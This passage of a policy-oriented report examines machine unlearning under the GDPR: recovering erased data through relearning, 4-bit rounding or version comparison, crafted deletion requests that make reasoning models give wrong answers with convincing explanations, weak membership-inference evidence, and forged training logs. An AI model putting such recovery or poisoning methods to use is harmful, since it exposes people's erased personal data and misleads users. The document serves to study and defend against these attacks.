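With α at zero nothing changes, and with α and β both at one the student starts from random weights. At its strongest setting, UNDO produced a model that resisted relearning as well as one fully retrained on filtered data, using 60–80% of the computation. If that ratio held for the 70-billion-weight model whose retraining would cost about $9 million, UNDO would cost $5.4–7.2 million. A developer could not afford that for each erasure request, but many developers already distil large models into smaller ones and could apply unlearning before they do.

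In a more realistic test with Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google, UNDO again slowed the relearning of hazardous knowledge. But the model scored 4.88% lower on general knowledge, and other methods had similar trade-offs. Lee and colleagues suspect that they distilled on too little text, an amount equal to 0.015% of the original pretraining data.

A related approach has worked on models that handle both images and text. In *Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation* (2025), accuracy on forgotten images rose only from 29.3% to 30.6% after retraining on a fifth of the forgotten data. Distillation currently looks like the most promising defence against relearning. But Lee and colleagues tested it on broad abilities, and removing one person's details may be easier or harder.

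### Side effects

Defences can damage a model's other abilities. Zhang and colleagues tried to make unlearning survive rounding by taking larger steps in the parts of the model most involved in the forgotten text. With gradient difference, this kept the Harry Potter score at zero even at 4 bits, but it also reduced the model's score on a truthfulness test from 35.1 to 0.2. With NPO, truthfulness did not suffer, but the model lost more of its related knowledge.

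According to *K-Bench* (2026), methods that intervene while the model runs, without changing its weights, avoid this damage but may leave the information in the model.

Unlearning can also expose the data it removes. Suppose the mean pitch of a clinic's hundred patients is 180 hertz, and it falls to 179.5 after the clinic deletes one patient. Anyone who has seen both figures can calculate her pitch:

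100 × 180 − 99 × 179.5 = 229.5 hertz

The clinic removed her data correctly, and the new mean contains nothing about her. The leak comes from the difference between the old and new means, so even exact unlearning doesn't prevent it.

Someone with copies of a language model from before and after a deletion can look for the deleted text by checking which text has changed in probability. *TRACE* (2026) develops attacks that reconstruct text after approximate unlearning, and cites a 2025 attack that extracts data even after exact unlearning. A developer can reduce the risk by processing many deletion requests together, so that each person's data accounts for less of the change.

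Deletion requests can be attacks. *Towards Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Large Reasoning Models in Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes how carefully chosen requests can make a model give wrong answers with convincing explanations, even when the developer uses exact unlearning. A developer that accepts every request automatically would be more exposed to these attacks than one that checks requests first.

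### How much access an attacker has

*Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) objects that relearning tests change the weights and so examine a new model. It recommends tests that change only the prompt. The objection is fair for a chatbot whose users can only send messages, but weaker for published weights, which anyone can train further. If a model relearns an answer that nobody could guess from text that doesn't contain it, the answer must have come from the weights it had before relearning.

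| Method of recovery | What it requires | Hosted chatbot | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking many times | Repeated queries | Possible, unless filters or query limits prevent it | Possible |
| Brief relearning | Training on a little text | Only if the provider offers fine-tuning | Possible |
| Rounding to 4 bits | The weight file | Only the operator can do it | Common in ordinary use |
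| Picking the least likely answer | Probabilities for all candidate tokens | Only if the provider reveals them | Possible |
| Comparing versions | The model before and after unlearning | Mostly limited to answers that users saved | Possible for anyone who kept the old file |

The experiments with memorised books in GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that fine-tuning services make hosted models more exposed to data recovery than they appear. An operator that compresses its model to save money could also accidentally restore unlearned data for all its users.

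### Means reasonably likely to be used

Under the EDPB's test, whether a model is anonymous depends on how likely it is that someone could extract personal data by such means. Unlearning can lower this likelihood without removing the data completely. An authority therefore has to decide which of the methods in the table to expect someone to try.

For a closed model, approximate unlearning may be enough to make extraction through queries unlikely, provided the operator controls access to fine-tuning and tests many answers to each question at the numerical precision used in deployment. But the EDPB's test also covers extraction from the weights, and the developer's own engineers could use every method in the table. The developer could argue that its engineers are not reasonably likely to do so, particularly if it keeps the weights secure and has deleted the original records, but it could not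 base that argument on unlearning alone.

A developer who releases a model's weights should expect people to try all these methods. Many people round the weights to 4 bits to run a model at home, and fine-tuning is a common reason to download one. If either brings back a person's details, the model would almost certainly fail the legal test. Before publication, the developer should repeat its extraction tests after rounding and after fine-tuning on similarly worded text, and compare the results with those from a model that was never trained on the data.

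Unlearning is much less useful once a developer has published the original weights. Releasing a corrected version would let people compare it with their old copies and work out what the developer had removed.

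## Can an outsider test whether data was used or has been removed?

A patient who suspects that a company trained a model on her voice usually can't inspect the training data or check a later claim that her recording was removed. She may still be able to query the model and try membership inference, which uses a model's behaviour to estimate whether a given example was in its training data. This can work well on small models trained for many passes over their data. On large language models it has often done little better than guessing, and even a positive result is hard to turn into proof.

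### From low loss to a likelihood ratio

Training lowers a model's loss on its training examples, so the model usually predicts those better than new ones. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016), Shokri, Stronati and colleagues used this difference to infer whether particular records had been used to train models built with commercial services from Google and Amazon. One of their datasets contained hospital discharge records, where being in the data reveals that someone was a patient.

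The simplest test treats any example with a low enough loss as a member of the training data. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) tried it on an image classifier, using equal numbers of photographs that the model had and had not been trained on. The test was right 60% of the time. But of the 1% of photographs with the lowest loss, where the test should have been most reliable, only 48% were members, because some photographs are easy to classify whether or not the model was trained on them. The test was much better at ruling photographs out, since the 1% with the highest loss were all non-members.

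Carlini and colleagues therefore compare each example with itself. Their likelihood-ratio attack has four steps:

1. Train many reference models that resemble the target model, half of them with the example in their training data and half without it.
2. Record the probability p that each reference model gives to the right answer, and convert it to log(p / (1 − p)), which spreads out values close to 0 and 1.
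3. Fit one bell curve to the results from the models that had the example and another to the results from those that did not.
4. Query the target model and calculate how well its result fits each curve.

The score is

ratio = likelihood of the result if the example was in the data / likelihood of the result if it was not

Suppose reference models trained with a patient's recording average 4 on this scale, those trained without it average 2, and both groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The company's model scores 4.5, which means it gives the right answer a probability of about 98.9%. That score is about 20 times (e³) as likely for a model trained with the recording as for one trained without it. Another patient has such typical symptoms that both groups average 4. A score of 4.5 is then equally likely in both groups, so it is no evidence of whether the recording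 was used.

With 256 reference models and a threshold that wrongly flagged 0.1% of non-members, the attack identified 8.4% of members in one set of photographs and 27.6% in a harder set. The simple loss test identified almost none. On sentences from Wikipedia, the attack identified only 1.4% of members.

### What a positive result is worth

Carlini and colleagues argue that these small percentages matter more than average accuracy. An attack that identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else is right 50.05% of the time on average, and so is an attack that has a 50.05% chance of being right about any user. Only the first attack does any harm. They therefore recommend that researchers report the true-positive rate (the share of members a test finds) at a low false-positive rate (the share of non-members it wrongly flags).

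An audit shows why false positives matter so much. Suppose 10,000 people ask whether a developer used their data, and 100 of them were in it. The test finds 20% of members and wrongly flags 1% of non-members. It flags 20 of the 100 members, and 99 of the 9,900 others. A flag is therefore right only about 17% of the time:

20 / (20 + 99) ≈ 0.17

If the false-positive rate fell to 0.1%, the test would wrongly flag about 10 people, and about two thirds of its flags would be correct. The proportion of members matters just as much. If 5,000 of the 10,000 people had been in the data, the original test would flag 1,000 members and 50 others, so 95% of its flags would be correct. A person asking about her own data rarely knows which of these situations she is in.

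A negative result is even less informative in the original audit. Of the 9,881 people who test negative, 80 were in the data, so a negative result lowers the chance that a person was in the data only from 1% to about 0.8%.

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) says that anyone making a claim about a single document should report both the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate and the share of flags that are correct, assuming a stated proportion of the tested documents were in the training data. A supervisory authority could reasonably ask for the same figures before acting on a complaint.

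### Results on language models

Researchers often summarise a test by its AUC, the chance that it gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, ran five tests on Pythia models with up to 12 billion weights. They knew which texts were members because the Pile, the models' public training data, comes with a separate portion that was not used to train them. No test scored above 0.6 on any kind of text except computer code. On the Pile as a whole, the best score for the largest model was 0.558.

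It is hard to test whether a language model was trained on a particular document, partly because developers have so much text that they usually train on it only about once, which leaves little trace of most documents. New documents are also hard to distinguish from training documents because they repeat a lot of the same text. In biomedical papers that the models had not seen, an average of 41% of seven-word sequences already appeared in the training data.

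Small differences in wording also changed the tests' results. When Duan and colleagues replaced a single word or word piece in a training text with a random one, the tests almost always classed the altered text as unseen. A complainant who tests her own copy of a forum post could therefore get a negative result if the developer's copy differs slightly, even though both copies reveal the same facts about her.

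Some earlier studies had reported much better scores, but they compared texts from different dates. Duan and colleagues reproduced the problem with Wikipedia articles, using members from before March 2020 and non-members from August 2023 or later. The same test on the same model scored 0.796, compared with 0.579 when both groups came from the same period. Articles from 2023 mention events and terms that cannot appear in the training data of a model trained in 2020, so a test can score well by detecting the age of a text.

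Those five tests used at most one reference model, which left open whether a stronger attack would succeed. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion weights to test this. They ran the likelihood-ratio attack with 128 reference models for each size. After one pass through a typical amount of training text, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. For one small model, it reached 0.797 after ten passes through the same data. This suggests that membership tests are more useful for a company's fine-tuned model, which may be trained on the same few thousand customer emails many times, than for the large model it is based on.

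Even this attack was unstable. For many texts, its answer could change with the order of the model's training batches. It is also far too expensive for most auditors. Training 128 full-size reference models would cost about $1.15 billion, at the $9 million estimated earlier for retraining a 70-billion-weight model. An auditor could train smaller reference models, but they would predict the target model's behavior less accurately.

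Research in 2026 has not removed these difficulties. *Pop Quiz Attack* (2026) still describes membership signals in language models as hard to isolate, because the data is so large and seen and unseen text overlap. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* examines how much the reference model matters, using OLMo 2, an open model with a published training recipe. It compares four levels of access, from no reference model to the same model trained without the document. The last is the strongest reference in the study. No real attacker would have it, but an authority could order a developer to produce one, at least for a small model or a short final stage of training.

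Papers disagree about whether access to the weights would help. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026), which studies classifiers, states that tests based on outputs are nearly as effective as those that use the weights, because the loss is the best single sign that an example was in the training data. According to *AttenMIA* (2026), testing language models often requires examining their internal states. Both may be right about the models they study. Access to the weights also lets a tester calculate the exact loss on any text, a figure that many chatbot providers do not reveal.

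### Why a membership test is weak proof

Anyone who accuses a developer in court needs to show that the test rarely accuses the innocent. In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024), Zhang, Das and colleagues argue that nobody can show this for a large commercial model. The number they need is

false-positive rate = P(positive result | the developer trained without the text)

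To measure the test's false positive rate, someone would have to train the model many times without the text and count how often the test still came out positive. An outsider can't do this because they don't know what else was in the training data or exactly how the developer trained the model, and they couldn't afford the computation.

Researchers have tried to estimate the rate from other texts instead. Using texts published after training has the same flaw as the Wikipedia comparison. Comparing texts from just before and just after the model's cutoff date reduces that problem, but helps only people who published something in those few weeks. The developer may also have last copied those people's websites a year before the cutoff, so none of those texts would be in the data.

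Even well-matched texts can't establish whether the disputed text was used, because the model's loss on that text may be unusual. Suppose a model trained without a certain article would still have a low loss on it half the time by chance, but never on other unseen articles. A test on the other articles would suggest a false-positive rate of zero, when the true rate for this article is 50%.

An author could also test whether a model predicts a published text better than earlier drafts that nobody else has seen. Zhang and colleagues challenge this test with a thought experiment. Suppose J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random, with "Leo Osborne" as likely as "Harry Potter", and a developer removed every excerpt of the books from its training data. Its model would still predict the text better with the name "Harry Potter", because reviews, Wikipedia and fan sites all use it. The test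 would then wrongly indicate that the developer had trained on the books.

The same could happen with the nurse's forum post. Even if a developer retrains the model without it, replies that quote it may make a test come out positive. The test would wrongly indicate that the post was used, although it would correctly suggest that the model had learned from text about her.

Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that membership inference tests often flag examples that were not in the training data but resemble ones that were. They describe how a developer could run the auditor's test on such examples to show a judge or jury how often it fails.

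Zhang and colleagues' argument is convincing for closed language models but weaker for the hospital's speech model, because an authority that had the other recordings could train a few hundred such models without the patient's recordings and measure the false-positive rate directly. Zhang and colleagues accept membership tests where the tester controls the training process. An unreliable test can also help an inspector decide which developer to visit first, since a false alarm would waste only some time.

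### Planted markers and extracted text

A website can avoid the problem by planting its own evidence. Before publishing a page, it picks a string at random from a large set and hides it in the page's code, where a crawler will copy it but readers will not notice it. Later, someone measures the model's loss on the real string and on the strings that the website could have picked but did not. If the developer never used the page, the real string has no reason to stand out. Zhang and colleagues show that

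false-positive rate ≤ k / N

where N is the number of possible strings and k is the lowest rank that counts as a positive result. With 1,000 possible strings and a rule that the real one must come first, the rate is at most 0.1%. This holds for any model, and the tester doesn't need to know anything about the rest of its training data.

The guarantee holds only if the string was chosen truly at random and doesn't influence anything else on the web. The website would also need to prove later that it hadn't picked the string after seeing the model's losses, perhaps by depositing a sealed record with a notary. A developer may strip hidden code from pages before training, and a string that appears only once may leave no measurable trace. Finding a marker is therefore good evidence that the page was used for training, but failing to find one is very little evidence that it wasn't.

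Markers also don't help people whose data a developer has already collected. They suit forums, newspapers and hospitals that expect others to copy their data. A forum could put a different marker on each member's page, so that a positive result would point to one member. If a member's marker still ranked first after the developer claimed to have removed her page, she would have strong grounds to complain. A lower rank wouldn't prove that the page had been removed, because the developer might have removed only the marker.

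Watermarking spreads a similar signal through the text. Software divides the vocabulary at random into "green" and "red" words and slightly favours the green ones as it generates text. A model trained on that text picks up the preference, which a tester can detect by counting how often green words appear in the model's output. According to Zhang and colleagues, this can work even if only 5% of the training text is watermarked. But it requires software to write or reword the text, which few people would accept for their own forum posts.

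A third kind of evidence needs no preparation. If a model outputs a long passage that could have continued in countless other ways, it almost certainly saw that passage in training. Zhang and colleagues give a rough bound:

false-positive rate ≲ number of prompts tried / number of plausible outputs

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model has memorised a phone number with seven unknown digits, which could take ten million values. If the tester tries 1,000 prompts, the chance that the model produces the right number by luck is about one in 10,000. This assumes that all the numbers are equally likely beforehand and that no prompt hints at the answer, as a similar fax number would.

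A model's ability to summarise a book is much weaker evidence that it was trained on the book, because it can learn the plot from Wikipedia. Some authors who sued OpenAI pointed out that ChatGPT could summarise their books.

Extraction also misses most of the training data. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts that their 2025 attack ranked most likely to be in the training data, and 713 of them were. The easiest of these to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. A developer cannot answer a complaint by pointing out that nobody has extracted the complainant's data, because the developer may still have used it.

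### Testing a whole collection

Weak evidence about single documents can add up. In *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (2024), Puerto, Gubri and colleagues combine the scores of many paragraphs and argue that membership inference does work on language models if the tester has many documents. This approach, known as dataset inference, tests whether a developer used a collection as a whole.

The arithmetic is favourable. If scores follow a bell curve, an AUC of about 0.556, close to the best result on the Pile, means that members score only 0.2 standard deviations higher than non-members on average. For one document, this difference disappears in the noise. But suppose a tester averages the scores of 800 documents and compares them with 800 similar ones that the developer never had. Chance alone would typically make the two averages differ by

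√(1/800 + 1/800) = 0.05 standard deviations

A difference of 0.2 is four times that, and would arise by chance about three times in 100,000. This assumes the documents are independent of each other and the two groups differ only in membership.

The second assumption is the hard one to meet, and Zhang and colleagues make the same objections to dataset inference. For example, a newspaper's unpublished drafts differ from its published articles, and other websites quote the articles. Unpublished data is easier to test. If the hospital had set aside the recordings of some randomly chosen patients before sharing the rest with a research partner, it would have a fair comparison group. The two groups of patients would differ only by chance, and nobody could have quoted the shared recordings on the web.

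The hospital could then test whether an insurer's model had learned from the shared recordings. A positive result would help enforce purpose limitation, because it could show that data given for psychiatric research had ended up in a commercial product. A patient could not learn from it whether her own recording was used. The test would also not help against an insurer that had lawfully bought the hospital's finished model, because that dispute would be about how the model was used rather than where its data came from.

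### Testing whether unlearning worked

In an audit of erasure, everyone agrees that the developer once used the data, and the auditor checks whether the model now behaves as if it had never been trained on that data. Many studies of unlearning check this with a membership test that applies the same rule to every example. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues found in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations to Avoid a False Sense of Privacy* (2024) that such tests make unlearning look more private than it is.

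One test of unlearning adapts the likelihood-ratio attack. For each example, it compares a group of models that were trained with the example and then made to unlearn it with a group that was trained without it. If unlearning works perfectly, both groups give the same range of results and the attack does no better than chance.

In the main experiment, the researchers trained 256 image classifiers and ran each unlearning method on 40 different selections of 200 images per classifier. Before unlearning, both the standard test and the new attack could tell members from non-members more than 78% of the time. After the two best unlearning methods, the standard test's accuracy fell below 55%, close enough to the 50% expected from guessing that it made unlearning look nearly successful. The new attack's margin above 50% was still two to three times as large as the standard test's.

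They then fine-tuned Google's language model PaLM 2 on 300 invented examples and made it unlearn 100 of them at a time. One group contained private details, such as a named woman's salary. After one common unlearning method, the attack was still correct in more than 80% of cases for the private details, while the standard test again gave a more reassuring result.

Some of the failures came from unlearning too much. With random strings, the method worked best after two rounds. By the tenth round, the attack was as accurate as before unlearning, because the model gave those strings a far lower probability than a model that had never seen them would. Each example needs a different amount of unlearning, but the methods apply the same amount to every example in a batch.

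The method can also harm people who did not ask for their data to be removed. One variant of gradient ascent made nearly 70% of the remaining training images easier to identify as part of the training set. A developer that tests only the data it was asked to remove would not notice this.

The attack requires a tester who knows the training method and can train many models, so its results overstate what an ordinary user could do. An authority should still prefer it to a weak test, which could pass a model even though a determined attacker would detect the data's influence.

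A positive result does not necessarily mean that the developer failed to remove the data, however. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) distinguishes the risk that a model reveals someone's past membership in the training data from the question of whether the developer removed that person's data. If excessive unlearning reveals that a psychiatric patient was once in the data, she has reason to object, but not to conclude that the hospital ignored her removal request.

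A model's outputs can also look right when nothing inside it has changed. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2026) presents two attacks on output tests that exploit this weakness, and concludes that no current check is both accurate and widely applicable. It proposes looking for evidence inside the model. Relearning tests serve a similar purpose, and both methods require the weights.

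*Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) tested eleven unlearning methods and found none that could forget data well, preserve the model's abilities, protect privacy and also give users evidence they could verify. The paper proposes that the developer add a signal after unlearning, so that an auditor comparing the old and new models can see a clear difference between the data the developer was asked to remove and the data it kept.

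Attackers could also use such a signal to learn who had asked for erasure, so a second component hides it from ordinary users. The auditor needs internal access to see it. The signal would help developers who want to prove that they acted on a request, but it seems less useful against a dishonest developer, who could presumably create the gap without removing much.

### Forged training records

Nobody can confirm exact unlearning from the weights alone. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) makes this argument and also shows how a developer could fake the training records.

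A training log records the model's weights at each step and the batch of examples used to compute the next weights. An authority can check the log by repeating a step from its saved weights with the listed batch, then comparing the result with the next saved weights. It has to allow a small error because chips differ in how they round numbers.

A dishonest developer can falsify the training log because each step uses only the average gradient of its batch. If a batch contains a patient's recording with a gradient of 5 and another recording with a gradient of 1, the average is 3. Two other recordings with gradients of 2 and 4 have the same average, so the developer can list those in the log instead. If the developer does this wherever the patient's recording appears, the log describes a model trained without that recording, and every step passes the check even though the model's weights haven't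 changed.

Real gradients have millions of entries or more, so a perfect match is much harder to find than in this example. Thudi and colleagues searched for batches whose gradients were close enough. They conclude that a developer must give outsiders a way to verify that it carried out the unlearning procedure.

*The Measure of Deception* (2025) describes two later studies that dispute how practical forgery is. One found exact forgery unrealistic because small rounding errors grow during training. The other found that forged batches typically leave larger errors than ordinary differences between computers do, so a careful check could detect them if the authority's tolerance for error is low enough.

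Thudi and colleagues' argument also doesn't make her data irrelevant to the forged model. The developer chose the substitute batches to imitate the effect of her recording, so her data still shaped the weights. If the model has memorised a distinctive phrase of hers, an extraction test might reveal it.

An authority could make forgery much harder by choosing the starting weights and batch order after the request arrives, because the developer would have to retrain the model instead of editing its old log. Retraining is a modest demand only for a small model such as the hospital's.

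Cryptography may let an outsider check an unlearning procedure without seeing the data. *zkUnlearner* (2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party prove a statement without revealing the underlying information. A hospital could in principle prove that it had followed the procedure without showing anyone its patients' recordings. The framework includes defences against two known ways of forging batches of training data. Such a proof covers only the data and computation it describes, so an inspector would still have to check that the developer had no second copy of the model.

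### What each outsider could establish

How much access an auditor needs depends on the claim. An auditor can show that a model reveals something just by querying it, but showing that a developer removed something requires records of how the model was made.

| Who tests | What they can use | What they could establish | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A complainant | Queries to a chatbot | That the model outputs a long passage or an unguessable detail about her | Whether the developer used her data, if nothing appears |
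| An auditor with the weights | Exact losses, planted markers, relearning tests, and comparison with the old model if available | That the model still holds particular information, or that a marked page was in the data | Whether the developer used unmarked data that left little trace |
| An authority with the training data and log | Searches of the dataset, repeated training steps, and reference models if the model is small | That her record was in the listed data, and whether the log is consistent with the weights | Whether the listed data is complete, and whether other copies of the model exist |

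For most complainants, an authority's search of the dataset would be more useful than any statistical test. If the nurse's name appears there, nobody needs to estimate the probability that the developer used her post. A search could miss the copy without her name, but a membership test would also miss it if she didn't know the copy existed.

Article 58(1) of the GDPR lets supervisory authorities demand the information they need for an investigation and access a controller's data and equipment. North American regulators have relied more on companies' own accounts, as in the OpenAI and Everalbum cases.

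According to Zhang and colleagues, claimants in lawsuits over training data have typically extracted their own text from the model, which is stronger evidence than a membership test. In the Munich case about song lyrics, the key evidence was also text that ChatGPT had produced. This kind of evidence works for publishers with long, distinctive works. A private person whose data appears on one web page will seldom have anything comparable, so she depends on an authority that can see the developer's records. Developers may not keep the necessary records by default, so an authority that wants to audit erasure has to require them before training begins.

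## Can a system be built so that data stays removable or tied to one purpose?

A hospital has more options for handling erasure requests if it prepares for them before training a model. It can leave data out, limit how much the model learns from any one patient, or keep the data in a part of the system that it can delete later. Most of these designs help delete records or remove their influence. Few restrict what the model can be used for, and most of those that do stop working once someone else has the weights.

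### Leaving data out

Deleting a record is easiest before training, while it is still a row in a dataset. The EDPB therefore suggests that developers wait a reasonable period between collecting a dataset and using it, to give people time to exercise their rights. It also suggests offering an unconditional opt-out and granting erasure requests even when none of the grounds in Article 17 applies.

Suppose the hospital finishes recording in March and starts training in September. If a patient changes her mind in June, the hospital deletes her file before any model is trained on it. Waiting delays training by six months, and it doesn't help people who don't know that a developer has their data, as is usually the case with web pages.

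Developers can also replace names with codes or, as the EDPB suggests for language models, with fake names and email addresses. A model can learn how people write emails without seeing anyone's real address. Codes protect the hospital's patients less well, because their voices still identify them. A thief could also use the list that links codes to names, but if the hospital destroys it, it may be unable to find the recordings of a patient who withdraws.

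In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing whole documents about a subject from the training data also keeps the knowledge out of the model. They trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on all the data and others without documents related to biological threats. Their filter removed documents containing at least two terms from a list, which made up 8.42% of the main training data. For the last stage of training, they also tried having a small classifier reread the documents the word list had flagged. This reduced the share removed at that stage from 9.36% to 4.96%, so a word list alone discards a lot of harmless text. The classifier used less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

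The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. On the removed subject, they did no better than chance when the researchers scored each possible answer separately, though they did somewhat better on ordinary multiple-choice questions. They also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens about that subject. O'Brien and colleagues report that a few hundred steps or fewer had undone earlier safeguards, which developers added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid one such safeguard but restored none of the missing knowledge in the filtered models.

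The filtered models still answered questions well when given a passage that contained the answer. A search tool could therefore supply the knowledge that the filter had removed.

The Chinese company Moonshot tried to limit hacking skills in a similar way. In October 2026 it reported that it had removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights it planned to publish. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, which was still far above the 33% scored by its predecessor, Kimi K3.

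One reason may be that Moonshot filtered too late. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that the new model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training, so anything the base had already learned about attacks probably stayed in the weights. Hacking also draws on general programming ability, which Moonshot was trying to improve. O'Brien and colleagues expect filtering to work for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the documents, but to work poorly for general tendencies such as toxic language.

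By that reasoning, filtering should work well for personal data. A phone number is precise and usually appears in few places, and an attacker can't fine-tune it back into the model without already having it. But the filter has to find the data first, and a search for the nurse's name would miss the pages that describe her without naming her.

Filtering can't help the applicants whom the insurer wants to screen. The hospital can leave out any patient's recording, but the model still has to be able to detect depression, because that is its purpose.

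### Limiting what a model learns from each record

Differential privacy keeps every record in the training data but limits how much any one of them can change the result. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every record and every set T of possible models,

P(training with the record gives a model in T) ≤ e^ε · P(training without it gives a model in T) + δ

and the same holds with the two probabilities swapped. This is the inequality for certified removal, except that it compares training with and without the record. A developer whose model meets it with a small ε has therefore largely dealt with a request to remove one record's influence before anyone makes it.

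To achieve this, the training program calculates a separate gradient for each example and shrinks any that exceeds a fixed length. It then adds random noise to their sum:

w(t+1) = w(t) − η · (sum of shortened gradients + noise) / n

where n is the number of examples in the batch. A patient with an unusual voice can push the weights no harder than the fixed length allows, and the noise helps to hide that push.

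The largest open model trained this way from scratch is VaultGemma, which Google released in 2025. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in *VaultGemma*, report that it has 1 billion weights and was trained with ε at most 2 and a δ of about one in ten billion. Developers have fine-tuned larger models with differential privacy. *Differentially-private text generation degrades output language quality* (2025) reports that five models, including one with 14 billion weights, wrote worse after such fine-tuning. Fine-tuning this way protects only the fine-tuning data, not anything the model memorised in pretraining.

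With ε = 2, no outcome is more than about 7.4 times as likely with a record as without it, apart from the tiny allowance δ. This also limits membership inference. A test that flags a text 0.1% of the time when it was not in the training data can flag it at most about 0.74% of the time when it was. Sinha and colleagues prompted VaultGemma with the beginnings of roughly a million training passages and detected no memorisation, although they detected some in every Gemma model trained without differential privacy.

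The "record" in VaultGemma's guarantee is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, however, and a person can appear in many of them. Seven documents in the training data mention the nurse. If each falls in a different sequence, the general rule is to multiply ε by seven, and the factor of 7.4 becomes

e^14 ≈ 1,200,000

Such a loose limit guarantees her almost nothing. The guarantee also counts each copy of a document separately, and Google's sampling could include the same document up to seven times. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, describes this as a general difficulty with text, where records about the same person are connected. The hospital could make a clearer promise, because it knows which recordings belong to each patient and can treat them as one record.

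In practice the nurse is probably safer than that calculation suggests. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues trained the small model GPT-2 on invented facts in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026). Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. With enough noise to bring ε to 13 or lower, it learned none of the invented facts, even those that appeared 60 times in each pass.

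That result is good for privacy but bad for a model that needs factual knowledge. The table compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, a Google model of about the same size trained without differential privacy, and with GPT-2 from 2019. The scores are percentages on tests of factual knowledge, school science and common sense.

| Model | Differential privacy | TriviaQA (facts) | ARC-Easy (science) | HellaSwag (common sense) |
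|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | Yes | 11.2 | 51.8 | 39.1 |
| Gemma 3 1B | No | 39.8 | 71.3 | 61.0 |
| GPT-2 1.5B | No | 6.0 | 51.1 | 47.9 |

Google's researchers conclude that private training currently produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from five years earlier. *VaultGemma* reports that it is also less stable and needs much larger batches and more computation. VaultGemma's batches contained about 518,000 sequences, while the hospital has only 2,000 recordings, so the same amount of noise would obscure far more of what the hospital wants the model to learn.

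A privately trained model also makes unsupported claims about things it failed to learn. Ramesh and colleagues asked models to write encyclopedia articles on scientific topics and checked each claim against Wikipedia, which supported 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims and 50.4% of Gemma 3's. They also fine-tuned GPT-J 6B on new articles about AI. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its share of supported claims from 32.9% to 37.7%, but private fine-tuning at ε = 8 lowered it to 31.6%, so the model had apparently learned nothing useful from the articles. A hospital would have to weigh the loss of accuracy against its patients' privacy.

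Differential privacy doesn't limit what anyone does with the model. If the hospital's model can still detect depression, it can also detect depression in the insurer's callers. Training with differential privacy may even make the model easier to sell, because the EDPB lists it among the techniques that support a claim that a model is anonymous, and the GDPR doesn't restrict the sale of anonymous models.

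### Keeping each owner's data in its own module

Sharded training makes deletion cheaper by confining each record to one of several small models. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, apply a similar idea to a large language model, with one part for each organisation that contributes data:

1. A developer trains a public model on data that anyone may use. Theirs had 7 billion weights and learned from 1 trillion tokens.
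2. Each data owner downloads it, adds a module that starts as a copy of some of its layers, and trains only that module on the owner's data. The public weights stay frozen, so that modules trained separately can later work together.
3. The owner hands over the module and keeps the data.
4. The developer combines the modules. For each token and at each layer, a component called the router scores the modules and selects the best few.
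5. If an owner withdraws, the developer deletes the module and its entry in the router.

At each layer, the combined model calculates

output = Σ s(i) · M(i)(x)

where x is the input, M(i) is a selected module and s(i) is the share the router gives it. Deleting a module takes its term out of the sum. Because no other module ever learned from that owner's data, the data's influence goes with it, and nobody has to retrain anything.

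The one exception comes from an optional last step that Shi and colleagues offer, which adjusts the whole router using public documents chosen for their resemblance to each owner's data. The remaining router entries may then still slightly reflect a withdrawn dataset. A developer that promises complete removal should skip the step or repeat it after each withdrawal.

In a test with public data and three other datasets, the public model alone averaged 36.9 points on 24 tasks. FlexOlmo reached 47.8, or 46.7 without the optional step. A similar model trained on all the data together reached 51.5, with about twice the computation. Keeping the data separable therefore lowered the score by four or five points, though FlexOlmo did slightly better than a joint model trained with the same amount of computation. FlexOlmo also takes more computation to run, and a version with three active modules needed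 2.5 times as much per answer as an ordinary model.

Shi and colleagues also took a larger version of the model and removed a module trained on news. The model got worse at writing news, and its other abilities hardly changed.

People may be able to extract data from a module while it is in use. When given the openings of 10,000 documents from the mathematics data, FlexOlmo reproduced 0.7% of the documents almost exactly, compared with 0.1% for a model not trained on that data. The mathematics module was trained on three passes through a small dataset, so most other modules probably leak less. Shi and colleagues recommend that owners of sensitive data train their modules with differential privacy.

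A hospital that contributed a module could withdraw all its patients' data at once. To remove one patient's data, it would have to retrain the module without it, which would still take much less computation than retraining the whole model. In Shi and colleagues' tests, each module was trained on 50 billion tokens, a twentieth of the number used for the public model. But the nurse's forum post would be in the public part, where her data has no separate module that could be removed.

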